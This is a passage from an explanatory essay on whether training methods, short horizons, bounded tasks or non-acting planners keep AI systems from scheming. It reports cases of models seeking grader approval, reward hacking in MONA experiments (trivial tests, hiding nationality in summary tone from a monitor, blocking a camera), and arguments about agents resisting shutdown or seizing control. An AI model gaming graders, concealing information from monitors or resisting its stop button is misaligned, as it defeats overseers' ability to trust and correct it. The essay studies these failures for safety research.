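The late version was honest mainly when it believed that honesty would score well, and it stated this openly in some of its written reasoning. As training went on, the model also moved further towards whatever coding style it believed the grader liked, even in trivial choices such as which kind of loop to write. Its response to other people's preferences changed comparatively little. These results were averaged over 14 coding tests. The researchers also measured a version of gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open models, that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33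 for the unmodified model.

The trend towards the grader appeared on only some tasks, and some models recognised the set-up as a test and based their choices on that. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a first attempt to repeat the experiment elsewhere, compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find the effect. It was one person's course project on a model with a different training history, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

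A model that works out what a grader will reward, and acts on that, is predicting the result of an action and scoring it. This is far from plotting over months, but training on results has given the model two parts of a planning loop, including a score its developers never meant it to pursue.

Several researchers have begun to explain such changes with the mathematics of population genetics, treating a habit as a gene that spreads if it pays. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an equation for how fast a behaviour spreads under one common method of reinforcement learning:

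dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · π(1 − π)

π is the share of the model's answers that show the behaviour, L is its log-odds, ln(π / (1 − π)), and t is training time. The advantage g is how far the rewards for those answers exceed the rewards for the rest, in standard deviations, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. π(1 − π) is about 0.01 for a behaviour in 1% of answers and 0.25 for one in half the answers, so the log-odds of the second rise about 25 times as fast. A rare behaviour with an advantage therefore spreads slowly at first and then quickly, while one with no advantage stays equally common. Beam's developers predicted changes during reinforcement learning better with both π and g than with π alone.

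Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a general framework, called trait selection decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computation favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. If a developer spreads 10,000 training updates evenly over ten kinds of task, 1,000 updates reinforce the special tricks for each kind. With 100 kinds, each kind's tricks get only 100 updates. Working out what the grader rewards helps in every task, so all 10,000 updates reinforce it in both cases. *Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking prevail even if it is very rare at the start. Developers want varied training because it makes models more useful, so this pressure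 may be hard to avoid for anyone who trains on results.

Consequence invariance is an attempt to set g to zero for the habit of steering the world. But a habit can spread without being rewarded directly. Biologists call it hitchhiking when a useless gene becomes common because it sits next to a useful one. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment that rewarded a language model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems, while researchers tracked internal features that the reward never measured. Over 20 updates, the direction in which the features moved was associated with their initial correlation with the reward. In LawZero's bound, this kind of accident would make C_bad larger than 1. The experiment used reinforcement learning, so it gives no estimate for a system trained towards a posterior, but it shows that removing the reward for a trait doesn't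 by itself keep the trait from spreading.

### Predicting a planner

Predicting a chess champion's next move requires finding good moves. Likewise, a system that predicts what a skilled group of criminals will do next may have to work out their best plan. It would then be running a planning loop towards the criminals' goal to answer an honest question. The loop could also arise without such a question, if the simplest explanation for some of the data involved a clever agent hiding its intentions.

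Bengio and colleagues reply that a posterior can contain models of malicious agents without being one. These agents have goals, but their goals play no part in choosing which probability the system reports. If the evidence pointed to a hidden schemer, an honest predictor would expect it to do harm, and the guardrail would become more cautious. People could also ask which explanations the predictor relied on and see the schemer among them.

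The reply separates the simulated planner's goal from the choice of output, without denying that the search takes place. An accurate predictor of planners probably runs planning loops, so Scientist AI would keep more of the loop than LawZero's contrast between a scientist and an agent suggests. LawZero wants to leave out a goal that concerns the system's own outputs. The simulated loop is also short-lived, because the predictor is designed to keep no memory between questions. A person who asks what a skilled attacker would do can still get the plan, and the safety argument leaves that case to others as misuse.

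### When a classifier becomes a player

A network can learn from a fixed archive of chess games to estimate the probability that a given move wins, without ever being rewarded for winning. One added line of code can run this classifier on every legal move and play the one with the highest estimate. This turns the network into a chess player without changing its weights. If three moves get 41%, 55% and 48%, the program plays the second.

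Leela's policy network is a real example. It learned to predict a search's choices and plays strongly without the search. The point applies beyond chess, because a one-step search that uses accurate long-run values chooses as well as a deep search. A very simple program would therefore be enough to turn a predictor that could accurately estimate distant outcomes into a long-horizon planner. On this objection, calling a system non-agentic describes only how people use its output, not the system itself.

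Bengio and colleagues accept that a system may be agentic even if its predictor is not, and they claim safety only for the predictor. The chess program and a network trained by rewarding wins still differ in where the goal is stored. In the chess program it is one readable line, and a programmer can replace "wins" with "draws" in a minute. In the network it is spread through the weights, where the trainers may not recognise it. The Sokoban network's trainers, for example, did not recognise that its goal did not depend on the length of its routes.

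The classifier would also keep answering other questions honestly. If someone asks whether its preferred move breaks a tournament rule, its training gives it no incentive to distort the answer, because no earlier reward depended on getting the move played. A reward-trained player might have learned to distort it. The guardrail needs this honesty from its predictor. Consequence invariance does not, however, make it any harder for someone to write the extra line of code.

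### Learning causes without experiments

A system that only studies a fixed record sometimes cannot tell cause from effect. Suppose police records show that 40% of streets have many patrols and much crime, 40% have few patrols and little crime, 10% have many patrols but little crime, and 10% have few patrols but much crime. The explanation that police send patrols where crime is high and the explanation that heavy patrolling provokes crime both fit these records perfectly.

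The two explanations predict different results if the police send patrols to streets picked at random. If crime attracts patrols, half of those streets would have a lot of crime, as before, but if patrols cause crime, 80% would. A predictor that considers the two explanations equally likely would answer 65%, which is wrong in either case, and more records of the same kind would not improve its answer. An agent could find out which explanation is right by sending patrols to some random streets and measuring the crime there.

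Bengio and colleagues concede that their theory needs informative data and that some causal models can't be told apart. They reply that the record already contains results from experiments people have run, including medical trials and repeated measurements. People or ordinary code could run more experiments, following criteria that auditors can check, and add the results to the next dataset. The predictor could help choose which experiments to run.

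This still allows feedback from consequences, but the feedback is slower and passes through people. It also brings back some of the risk, because a system that picks experiments, learns from the results and picks again is running a loop. Bengio and colleagues require that any learned component choosing such steps have better prediction as its only measure of success. They warn that training the predictor itself on feedback from its own actions would bring back the pressure they want to exclude.

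The rule would be harder to follow in commercial practice. It forbids using the outcomes of deployment to select future predictors, so a company that kept the design its customers liked best would break it. Most companies choose their next product this way.

### A hidden optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues described mesa-optimisers, which are trained models with their own internal search and goal. Such a model might answer accurately throughout training and begin to mislead people only when the stakes were real. Keeping consequences out of the training signal wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because search is also useful for accurate prediction.

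Bengio and colleagues argue that to mislead people, the system would have to depart from the posterior in a coordinated way on the guardrail's questions. Training penalises every such departure it samples and rewards none. The system's more deliberate answers also rest on explanations written in ordinary language, so a hidden aim would have to appear in those explanations or make the stated probabilities inconsistent. They admit that a network could hold beliefs that never appear in words.

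Their answer is strong against a network that misleads often but weak against one that rarely does, because training samples a limited number of questions and misleading answers to a few unusual ones add almost nothing to the loss. The argument again depends on the claim that predictors which mislead only on such questions are rare and that training doesn't favour them.

There is little evidence on whether prediction alone produces goals. Language models that had learned mostly by predicting text planned a word or two ahead, and OpenAI found that unwritten reasoning improves with pretraining, so some capacity for internal search seems to develop without any reward for results. These findings don't show that a model forms a standing goal. *Beam Model Technical Report* refers to industry findings that most behaviours relevant to safety are already present before reinforcement learning begins,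 although their frequency can then change dramatically. If many of those behaviours come from imitating people, dropping reinforcement learning alone would leave them in place, and labelling by source may matter as much as consequence invariance.

Bengio and colleagues suggest training an existing language model further on labelled data with their objective, which would be cheaper than building Scientist AI from scratch. Researchers could then give the original and retrained models the contradictory documents about graders and developers that Højmark's team used, and see which one still keeps its promises.

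## What do short horizons and bounded tasks achieve?

Consequence invariance suits a system that only answers questions. A developer who wants a system to repair software or run a warehouse will usually train it on results, but can still limit how far into the future those results count. Scheming against human overseers tends to bring losses at first and gains later, so a system that ignores the later gains should have no reason to start.

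### A third choice for the firm

The firm with the half-finished product could sell it for 2 or build for a discounted 4.5. Suppose it has a third action, "take control", which costs 1 now and pays 4 at every later step without end. The discount factor is still 0.9. The best choice now depends on how many steps the planner counts:

| Steps counted | Sell | Build | Take control | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
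| 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 | sell |
| 2 | 2 | 4.5 | −1 + 3.6 = 2.6 | build |
| 3 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.6 + 3.24 = 5.84 | take control |
| no limit | 2 | 4.5 | 35 | take control |

The last row uses the value of the state reached by taking control. A reward of 4 at every step, discounted by a factor of 0.9 each time, adds up to 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40. Taking control is therefore worth −1 + 0.9 × 40 = 35.

The planner that looks one step ahead and sells will act differently if it also has a stored estimate of each next state's long-run value. It may have learned the figure of 40 from past experience. Its search is as short as before, but its horizon is now unlimited, so it scores taking control at 35 and chooses that action. Shortening the search while leaving a long-run estimate in the system reduces the computation needed for planning but doesn't make the planner less far-sighted.

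A lower discount factor also shortens the horizon, but only gradually. With no limit on the number of steps, taking control scores higher than building whenever −1 + 4γ/(1 − γ) > 5γ, which simplifies to 5γ² > 1, or γ above about 0.45. A planner with a lower γ than that would be useless for most work. A cut-off after two steps works better, because control then scores lower than building at any discount factor (4γ − 1 is always less than 5γ). But the cut-off protects the firm only because the rewards of control come slowly. If control gave a reward of 7 per step, the two-step planner would score it at −1 + 6.3 = 5.3 with γ = 0.9, and choose it.

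### Cutting off the planner's future

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) limits how far ahead an agent plans in a design for artificial general intelligence, meaning hypothetical machines that match or exceed people at general problem-solving. The design separates the learning world, where the agent acts and gathers its records, from the planning world, a model it uses to compare possible actions. Engineers normally make the planning world as accurate as they can, but Holtman deliberately makes it inaccurate by having it end after N steps, even though the agent will go on acting indefinitely. The agent makes a new plan at every step, always with the same N-step limit.

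An agent that plans only N steps ahead never invests in new abilities that pay off later than that, so its overseers have less to foresee. Mistakes in how the reward function values the distant future have no immediate effect on safety. Holtman adds that if people ever had to fight the agent, they could exploit its short planning horizon.

Some of Holtman's other safeguards limit the whole run. One stops the agent after a fixed number of steps, in case its overseers can no longer do so. Another stops it when the total reward it expects rises above a set maximum, a sign that it has become unexpectedly powerful. With a maximum of 10, the far-sighted firm would stop when it found an option worth 35, before taking it. The planning world contains none of these stops, so the agent has no direct reason to avoid them.

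An agent with a short planning horizon may still have an indirect reason to block its stop button. In Holtman's example, an agent that earns reward for paper clips considers threatening people to make them help, and its model of human reactions predicts that threats work better once it has blocked the button. Holtman concludes that no single mechanism removes all the risk and recommends using several at once. The design also depends on the search, the reward function and the planning horizon N being separate parts that an engineer can set, which they are not in a large trained network.

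### Bounded services

The engineer Eric Drexler proposed limiting the task instead of the planner. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that advanced AI could be a large collection of services rather than one agent with long-term goals. Each service would do a defined job with limited time and resources, then deliver a result. One might translate a contract, another design a pump, and another test the design. Some would develop new services, so the collection could grow to cover any task people wanted done, and AI could speed up AI research without any single system improving itself.

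A system with a short, bounded task has little to gain from resources that outlast the task. A service that must deliver a pump design by noon, for example, gains nothing from money or influence it would hold next year. Route planners already do bounded tasks of this kind. People can also order designs from several separate services, ask other services to criticise them, and choose one.

A string of bounded jobs can still add up to a long campaign. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the software company Salesforce that spent ten days reproducing a published result about reinforcement learning, while a person checked in once a day. No single part of it ran for the whole ten days. At intervals, a timer triggered a language model to read a few short files, make decisions, hand out work and update the files. This happened 211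 times, and worker models ran 438 separate sessions. The main model lost its context, the text it has in view, 47 times and resumed from the files each time, with no change to any model's weights.

Nijkamp and colleagues present this as one successful case, not a benchmark. Each session was close to a bounded service in Drexler's sense, but together the sessions served one goal for ten days. The long horizon was in the files and code around the models, so an auditor who examined only single sessions would have missed it. But the files made the agent easier to supervise, because they were readable and recorded which decisions the agent had to leave to a person.

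### Training one step at a time

A cut-off or a job description doesn't change what a network learned in training. Reinforcement learning on a long task credits early steps for the final score, which teaches the network to set things up for later. In *MONA*, a Google DeepMind study, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to prevent this without giving up long tasks. Their concern is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. Some hacks need only one bad action. Multi-step hacks need several actions that raise the score only in combination, and overseers find them harder to spot because each action may look harmless.

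MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest

r(s, a) + γV(s′)

as in the Bellman equation. MONA leaves out V, the value of the next state, and trains each step on

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an approval score. An overseer sets r_A by judging how much the action will help later, without seeing what follows.

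In the firm's case, an overseer who expects building to lead to a sale would give it an approval score of 4.5. An overseer who sees no good in taking control would give that 0, for a total of −1, so the firm would learn to build. Like the one-step planner with a stored estimate, this method adds a figure for the future to a single step. But the planner's 40 came from experience of what control yields, while the overseer's 0 is a person's judgement of whether taking control is a good idea. The system can therefore learn long plans, but only those that the overseer understands well enough to approve.

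### What MONA prevented

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments, using the same rewards for both. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, earning reward first for valid tests and then for a program that passed them. The researchers had told the model to be a bad programmer so that training could improve it. Under ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured score rose, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it got a lower measured score but wrote better programs.

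In another environment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten text alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training the model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than it could have without using nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more harshly for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and to use that difference in tone when making its decision. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary model's score collapsed and the MONA model's did not change. The MONA model scored about as well as a model can without using nationality.

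The monitor may not have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid the information. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began.

The third environment was a grid on which an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 at each step. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. An agent can cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then putting both boxes in the hole. The researchers could solve this game exactly, which let them vary how many steps ahead the training optimised. When the approval score was accurate and training optimised over only one step, the agent pushed in one box as intended. When training optimised over more steps, the agent became more likely to block the camera. When the researchers added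 random errors to the approval score, the agent needed to optimise over more steps to do the task at all, but even with large errors, some number of steps gave good results without cheating.

### Where MONA fails and what it costs

Approval has to come from a judgement made before the outcome is known. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers instead ran a fixed copy of the model on the rewritten application and used the result of its decision as the approval score. The model soon learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary again, because the copy responded to the tone. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of ways to set approval, from an overseer's own prediction, to prediction markets and simulations, to measuring what really happened. The last is ordinary reinforcement learning. Even a prediction market could lead the overseer to approve a hack without understanding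 it, since traders who noticed the hidden code would bet on a high score.

MONA doesn't help with single-step hacks. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognised the test cases and printed the expected answers. The system also still gains by misleading the overseer about its current action. Each step therefore has to be small enough for an overseer to judge. This gets harder as systems improve, because one reply from a very capable system could contain a long program. MONA also removes only the incentive that this training creates, so a network could keep far-sighted habits from earlier training on human text.

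A system trained with MONA cannot learn good plans that nobody would approve in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have marked it down, so a MONA-trained player would probably never have learned it. They advise against using MONA on present systems, where they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking. They expect it to become useful when developers can no longer do this reliably, because ordinary training against a monitor can teach a system to evade the monitor. For example, an agent that a company trains to make money might start sending malicious software, get caught by a scanner, and learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code would earn no extra approval,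 even if the overseer had never thought of that trick.

### Does short training stay short?

A network might become good at long tasks without any reward for them, because skills learned on short tasks can carry over. In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) study systems that receive a goal, such as a place to reach, and train only on nearby goals. They prove that, under certain conditions, the skills can carry over completely to distant goals.

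The proof doubles the distance at each step. Suppose a system takes the best route to any goal within 10 metres. The best route to a goal 20 metres away passes through a waypoint at 10 metres. If the system heads for the distant goal exactly as it would for the waypoint, a condition called planning invariance, it starts on the best route, and once it reaches the waypoint, the goal is within 10 metres. The same argument extends the range to 40 metres, then 80, and so on. A network can meet the condition by storing distances that obey the triangle inequality, which means that the distance from A to C is never greater than the distance by way of B.

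Real networks succeed less often each time the distance to the goal doubles. Myers and colleagues write η (eta) for the share of the success rate that remains after each doubling. On a simple navigation task, η was about 0.8 for a method with the triangle inequality built in and about 0.5 for several others. At 0.8, a system that always succeeds at 10 metres would succeed 0.8³ = 51% of the time at 80 metres, after three doublings. At 0.5, it would succeed 12.5% of the time. Myers and colleagues also trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals at most 10 metres away and tested it on more distant ones. Some skill carried over, and how much depended on the training method and the network's design, but no method generalised perfectly.

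These systems had to be good at short journeys everywhere, including around the distant goal, and no training covers all of an open world. A person also chose each goal, so the robot learned to travel further but not to pick distant goals for itself. The result is therefore more about ability than motive. Still, it means a developer cannot cap what a system can do by keeping its training tasks short.

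Developers may have reasons to keep training tasks short anyway. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) reports that policies trained to copy recorded behaviour got worse at reaching nearby goals as their training goals became more distant, although some mixtures of near and distant goals avoided most of the loss. A developer could train on short tasks because it works better and still end up with a system that handles long ones.

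In a 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo proposed agents that run scientific experiments over hours or days but lose coherence after a week or a month, because nothing in their training has given them long-term memory. Yudkowsky agreed that limiting a system's attention window, the stretch of text it can take into account, was an obvious way to reduce the danger, but he didn't think such measures would make a system safe, even in combination. He warned that the system could still get information about earlier events from whatever remained in view. He also recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model, had trained with a window of about 380 tokens and then worked with about 4,000. Given that increase, he would not have been surprised by a second tenfold increase. Ngo said that a second would surprise him a little, but that he expected it to happen eventually.

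Engineers now deliberately use the leak that Yudkowsky described. The Salesforce agent's model lost track of its task 47 times in ten days, as Ngo's agents would have, and used the files to pick it up again each time.

### Does skill at long tasks bring goals with it?

Nate Soares, who moderated that conversation, doubts that a system could become good at long tasks without acquiring goals. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he defines wanting by outward behaviour, so a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. People might say that a blender wanted to blend apples if it crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Long real-world projects run into surprises, and a system that changed its target at each one would rarely finish. A system that does finish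 must keep returning to its target, so it wants that target in Soares's sense.

Soares adds that a system's target may differ from the one its trainers intended. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans invented birth control. A system that has an unintended target and is very good at getting past obstacles would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

Soares calls the link between long tasks and wanting almost tautological, largely because of how he defines wanting. Suppose someone asks a language model for advice at every setback in a long project and carries out what it suggests. Together they keep returning to the target, so in Soares's sense they jointly want it. But the model holds no target between questions, and if the person stopped asking, nothing would resist. A review posted below the essay accepts the link but suggests three ways to avoid a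 system that fights its operators. The system might also want to act with integrity, and want this more than it wants to finish. Developers might make it persistent in its tasks but not in opposing its operators. Or people might stay in the loop and never build a system that completes long tasks alone.

The evidence for a link between short tests and performance on long tasks is thin. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* compares scores on short tests of traits such as persistence and adaptability with scores on SWE-Bench, a set of real software problems. A test of adaptability based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-Bench, where 1 is perfect, and three other tests had correlations above 0.8. But stronger models tend to do better at almost everything, so correlations like these are to be expected whatever the cause. Everitt and colleagues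 measured goal-directedness separately from ability and found that capable models often left their abilities unused, which suggests that goal-directedness is partly independent of ability.

### How long a task models can finish

Models now complete tasks long enough to test these arguments. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs for it. METR defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. This measures how demanding a task the model can complete, which is different from the horizon of an objective. The model may need much less time than the expert.

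In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours on software tasks, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after it, had one of about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra had guessed in January that the longest would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. METR published new results in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models including GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would reach about ten working weeks a year later.

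The growth trend in AI time horizons is better established than the horizon lengths themselves. For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's collection contained few tasks that long. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the lengths 2.3 times too high or too low. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

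Models do worse on tasks whose results a program cannot check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work because success is vague or slow to appear. MONA's approval scores could in principle supply the missing reward, but this would take a great deal of expert judgement.

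Developers have little commercial reason to shorten horizons for work that can be checked, since customers pay for longer tasks. This is one reason some researchers want governments to forbid the most capable long-term planning agents. Disclosure would be a milder measure. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) counts the choice of horizon among the main risks in designing reinforcement learning systems and proposes that developers publish a record of such choices. The record would show the horizon the developer intended, but the network could have learned a longer one.

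An examiner could test for a longer horizon by giving a model, during a job, the chance to do slightly worse work in exchange for something useful only after the job ends, such as a saved password. A model whose objective stops at the end of the job would have no reason to accept, however many weeks the job took.

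## Is a planner safe if it cannot act?

Short tasks are enough for jobs like repairing software, but some work people want from AI, such as finding a cure for cancer, needs plans that look years ahead. A designer could let a system make such plans but give it no way to carry them out. The system would search for plans and print the best one, and people would decide whether to act on it.

The firm with the half-finished product shows the appeal of a planner that cannot act. With no limit on its horizon, the firm's planner scored selling at 2, building at 4.5 and taking control at 35, so it took control. If the planner only prints those scores, the owner can read the list, cross out "take control" and build. But that check is easy because the list has only three entries and the dangerous one is clearly labelled. A more capable planner might print thousands of entries, many in terms the owner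 can't follow.

### The tool and the agent

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) made the best-known case for a planner that only reports its plans. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time, was explaining why it did not recommend donations to Yudkowsky's organisation. His example was Google Maps, which shows the best route it finds and leaves the driving to the user. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it.

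Karnofsky described the difference between a tool and an agent with two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action would most increase a quantity P, given a fixed set of data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the action, its likely effects along the way, and other actions that also score well. Karnofsky's tool therefore has the same world model, score, search and horizon as the agent, and lacks only the action channel.

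The tool's instructions do not include raising P. Karnofsky thought it was a mistake to say that such a program wants anything, and he saw no reason to expect it to deceive people. It might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong answer first, as ordinary software does. He contrasted such a tool with an AI in a box, which has its own goal and which people hold captive.

Some of Karnofsky's critics argued that a planner needs to gather data, and that gathering data is itself a way of acting. He replied that a tool could explain which data would help and leave the collecting to people. They could let it collect more on its own in areas where its proposals had proved sound. A tool could also help people test a goal safely before giving it to an agent.

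### What the short program leaves out

Yudkowsky answered within weeks in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a program of about ten lines that goes through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, scores that outcome against the user's request, and reports the highest-scoring one. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody knew how to write four of its parts: working out what the user wants, predicting consequences, finding a good plan without trying every plan, and explaining the result.

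Yudkowsky used Rubik's Cube to show how much the search alone requires. A program can calculate exactly what any sequence of turns does to a cube. Even so, people took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. They did it by studying the cube's structure and inventing new methods. He concluded that a planner able to beat people at such problems would have to do original research and write its own code, not just look up routes.

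A planner's explanation may be as hard to understand as its plan. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, chose each move by searching a vast number of positions, so an honest explanation of a move would be the whole search. If a planner proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, the planner's users may be unable to check that the protein folds as predicted.

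A designer might then require that people understand the plan. Yudkowsky used a reader's example to show how this can go wrong. Someone asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the planner answers that the patient will die soon, with 99.999% certainty. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the disease is gone, the cost is zero, and the prediction was correct. If plans were scored only on their outcomes, a planner might score higher by giving a false explanation that led people to a good result.

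Yudkowsky called the instruction to make suggestions but not act "just more English", because a programmer still has to turn it into mathematics. He left open whether a planner that only reports is the best design. He had tried to work out precisely what people gain when they approve an AI's suggestion, but said he hadn't got far.

### Scoring the plan or the reader's response

The trouble in the disease example comes from a score that depends on how the patient reacts. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, discussed this problem in *Tools versus agents* (2012). He imagined asking a superintelligent tool to prevent human suffering. Its list might start with hundreds of ways to kill everyone, followed by hundreds of ways to lobotomise everyone. He thought the list would still be useful, because the designers could see that they had set the wrong score and correct it.

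A realistic plan would be harder to judge than that list. Its steps might be funding a laboratory, emailing a politician or typing a series of commands, and people would depend on the tool's summary to know what those steps would lead to. Armstrong called the ability to summarise "nearly the entirety of the problem". People couldn't train that ability just by choosing the best summaries, because they wouldn't know what the summaries left out. They could use toy problems with known answers, but success there would not guarantee honest summaries of plans that affect everyone.

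The way a planner scores plans can favour persuasion. Suppose a town asks for a plan against flooding. New drains would be worth 10 if built, but an honest summary gives them only a 30% chance of approval. A sea wall would be worth 6, and an attractive summary gives it a 90% chance. If the planner scores each plan as though the council will carry it out, the drains score 10 and the wall scores 6. If it scores what will probably happen after the council reads the report, the drains score 0.3 × 10 = 3 and the wall scores 0.9 × 6 = 5.4.

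In Armstrong's example, an agent could carry out a plan to kill people one after another, but a tool that relies on people to carry out its plans would score that plan badly, because they would stop after the first few deaths. It would give high scores to plans that people won't want to stop, or can't stop once they have begun. Those plans are also likely to give the tool a role, because a superintelligent planner is one of the best resources for carrying out any plan. Armstrong judged a tool slightly safer than a free agent.

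Several readers objected that he had assumed a planner nobody can see into. One pointed to spam filters, whose method is clear even though no one reads the weight given to every word. Another thought that a tool that only reports the highest-scoring plans is not itself scored on what people do next. A designer can choose that scoring rule, and the town would then get an honest ranking. But the summary still has to be judged by a separate standard. If developers train the summariser on readers' approval, as they do with current language models, its score will again depend on how readers respond.

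### Forecasts that change their own subject

The same difficulty affects a system that gives no plans at all. An oracle, in this literature, is a system that only answers questions. Suppose it forecasts whether a bank will fail, and write f(p) for the probability of failure once people have read the forecast p. A published forecast is accurate when

f(p) = p

Suppose customers ignore any forecast under 10%, and the bank then has a 2% chance of failing. A forecast above 90% starts a run, and the bank then has a 99% chance of failing. Forecasts of 2% and 99% are therefore both accurate. A common way to score forecasts is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which counts as 1 for failure and 0 for survival. For an accurate forecast p, this error averages p(1 − p), which is 0.0196 for 2% and 0.0099 for 99%. An oracle trained to reduce its average error would do better by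 causing the run.

For some questions, no answer stays accurate once it is published. If a forecast that puts the chance of heavy traffic above 50% keeps so many drivers at home that the real chance falls to 10%, and any other forecast leaves it at 80%, every published forecast will be wrong.

In 2017, Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a way around this called a counterfactual oracle. Before anyone sees an answer, a random device sometimes erases it, perhaps once in 100 times. The developers then wait to see what happens and score the erased answer against the result. When people do read an answer, the oracle gets the same fixed reward whatever happens. The forecast therefore affects the reward only when nobody reads it, and in those cases the best forecast for the bank is 2%.

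The method only predicts what would happen if people received no answer from the oracle. That helps with an approaching storm, but it doesn't show what would happen if they followed the oracle's advice, which is often what they want to know. A plan for curing cancer can't be scored this way, because nobody tries the plan after it is erased. If one answer in 100 is erased, a thousand questions yield only about ten scores. If the operators respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle and reading its answer, a forecast is influencing events again.

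For questions the method can't handle, Armstrong and O'Rorke suggested having the oracle choose from a short list of answers that people wrote in advance. Choosing one of 1,024 candidate drugs conveys only 10 bits of information (2¹⁰ = 1,024), which leaves little room for a persuasive message. The oracle could still pick a harmful drug, so the people who write the list have to keep such drugs off it.

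LawZero's Scientist AI uses a question of the same form. When its guardrail estimates the risk of giving no answer, the forecast cannot depend on how people would react to an answer. When it estimates the risk of releasing an answer, the text of that answer is already fixed, and the estimate could affect what happens only if somebody published the estimate too.

### The danger in the search

A planner that does not consider its readers may still output a dangerous plan. In a 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested that solving intellectual problems seemed less dangerous than achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky replied that "every AI output effectuates outcomes in the world". In his view, the danger arises when solving a problem requires a powerful system to think about subjects in which harmful strategies are easy to find, whether or not the programmers describe the work as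 intellectual.

Raymond Arnold's *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (2022) gives a fuller version of this argument, paraphrasing a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth asked him to imagine a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work, before anyone has chosen or carried out a plan. Most of the plans fail. Most of those that might work involve acquiring resources and pursuing the goal despite obstacles, because this helps with almost any difficult goal. Most ways of acquiring resources are bad for people, because human values are complicated and few plans happen to respect them.

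Wentworth expressed the last step in bits, where each bit is one yes-or-no detail that a plan has to get right. If both answers are equally common, about half of all plans get one detail right. Ten independent details leave about one plan in a thousand, and 30 leave about one in a billion. It takes few details to specify a plan that pursues an aim by gathering resources, and many more to specify one that does so in a way people would accept.

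Arnold imagined a careful researcher who would read the plans and reject the bad ones. This safeguard works only if the researcher can recognise a bad plan and can read enough plans to reach a good one. Suppose one workable plan in 10,000 is harmless, and the researcher catches 99% of the others. Out of 10,000 workable plans, the researcher would pass the harmless one and about 100 harmful ones, so a plan that passes would have about a 1% chance of being harmless.

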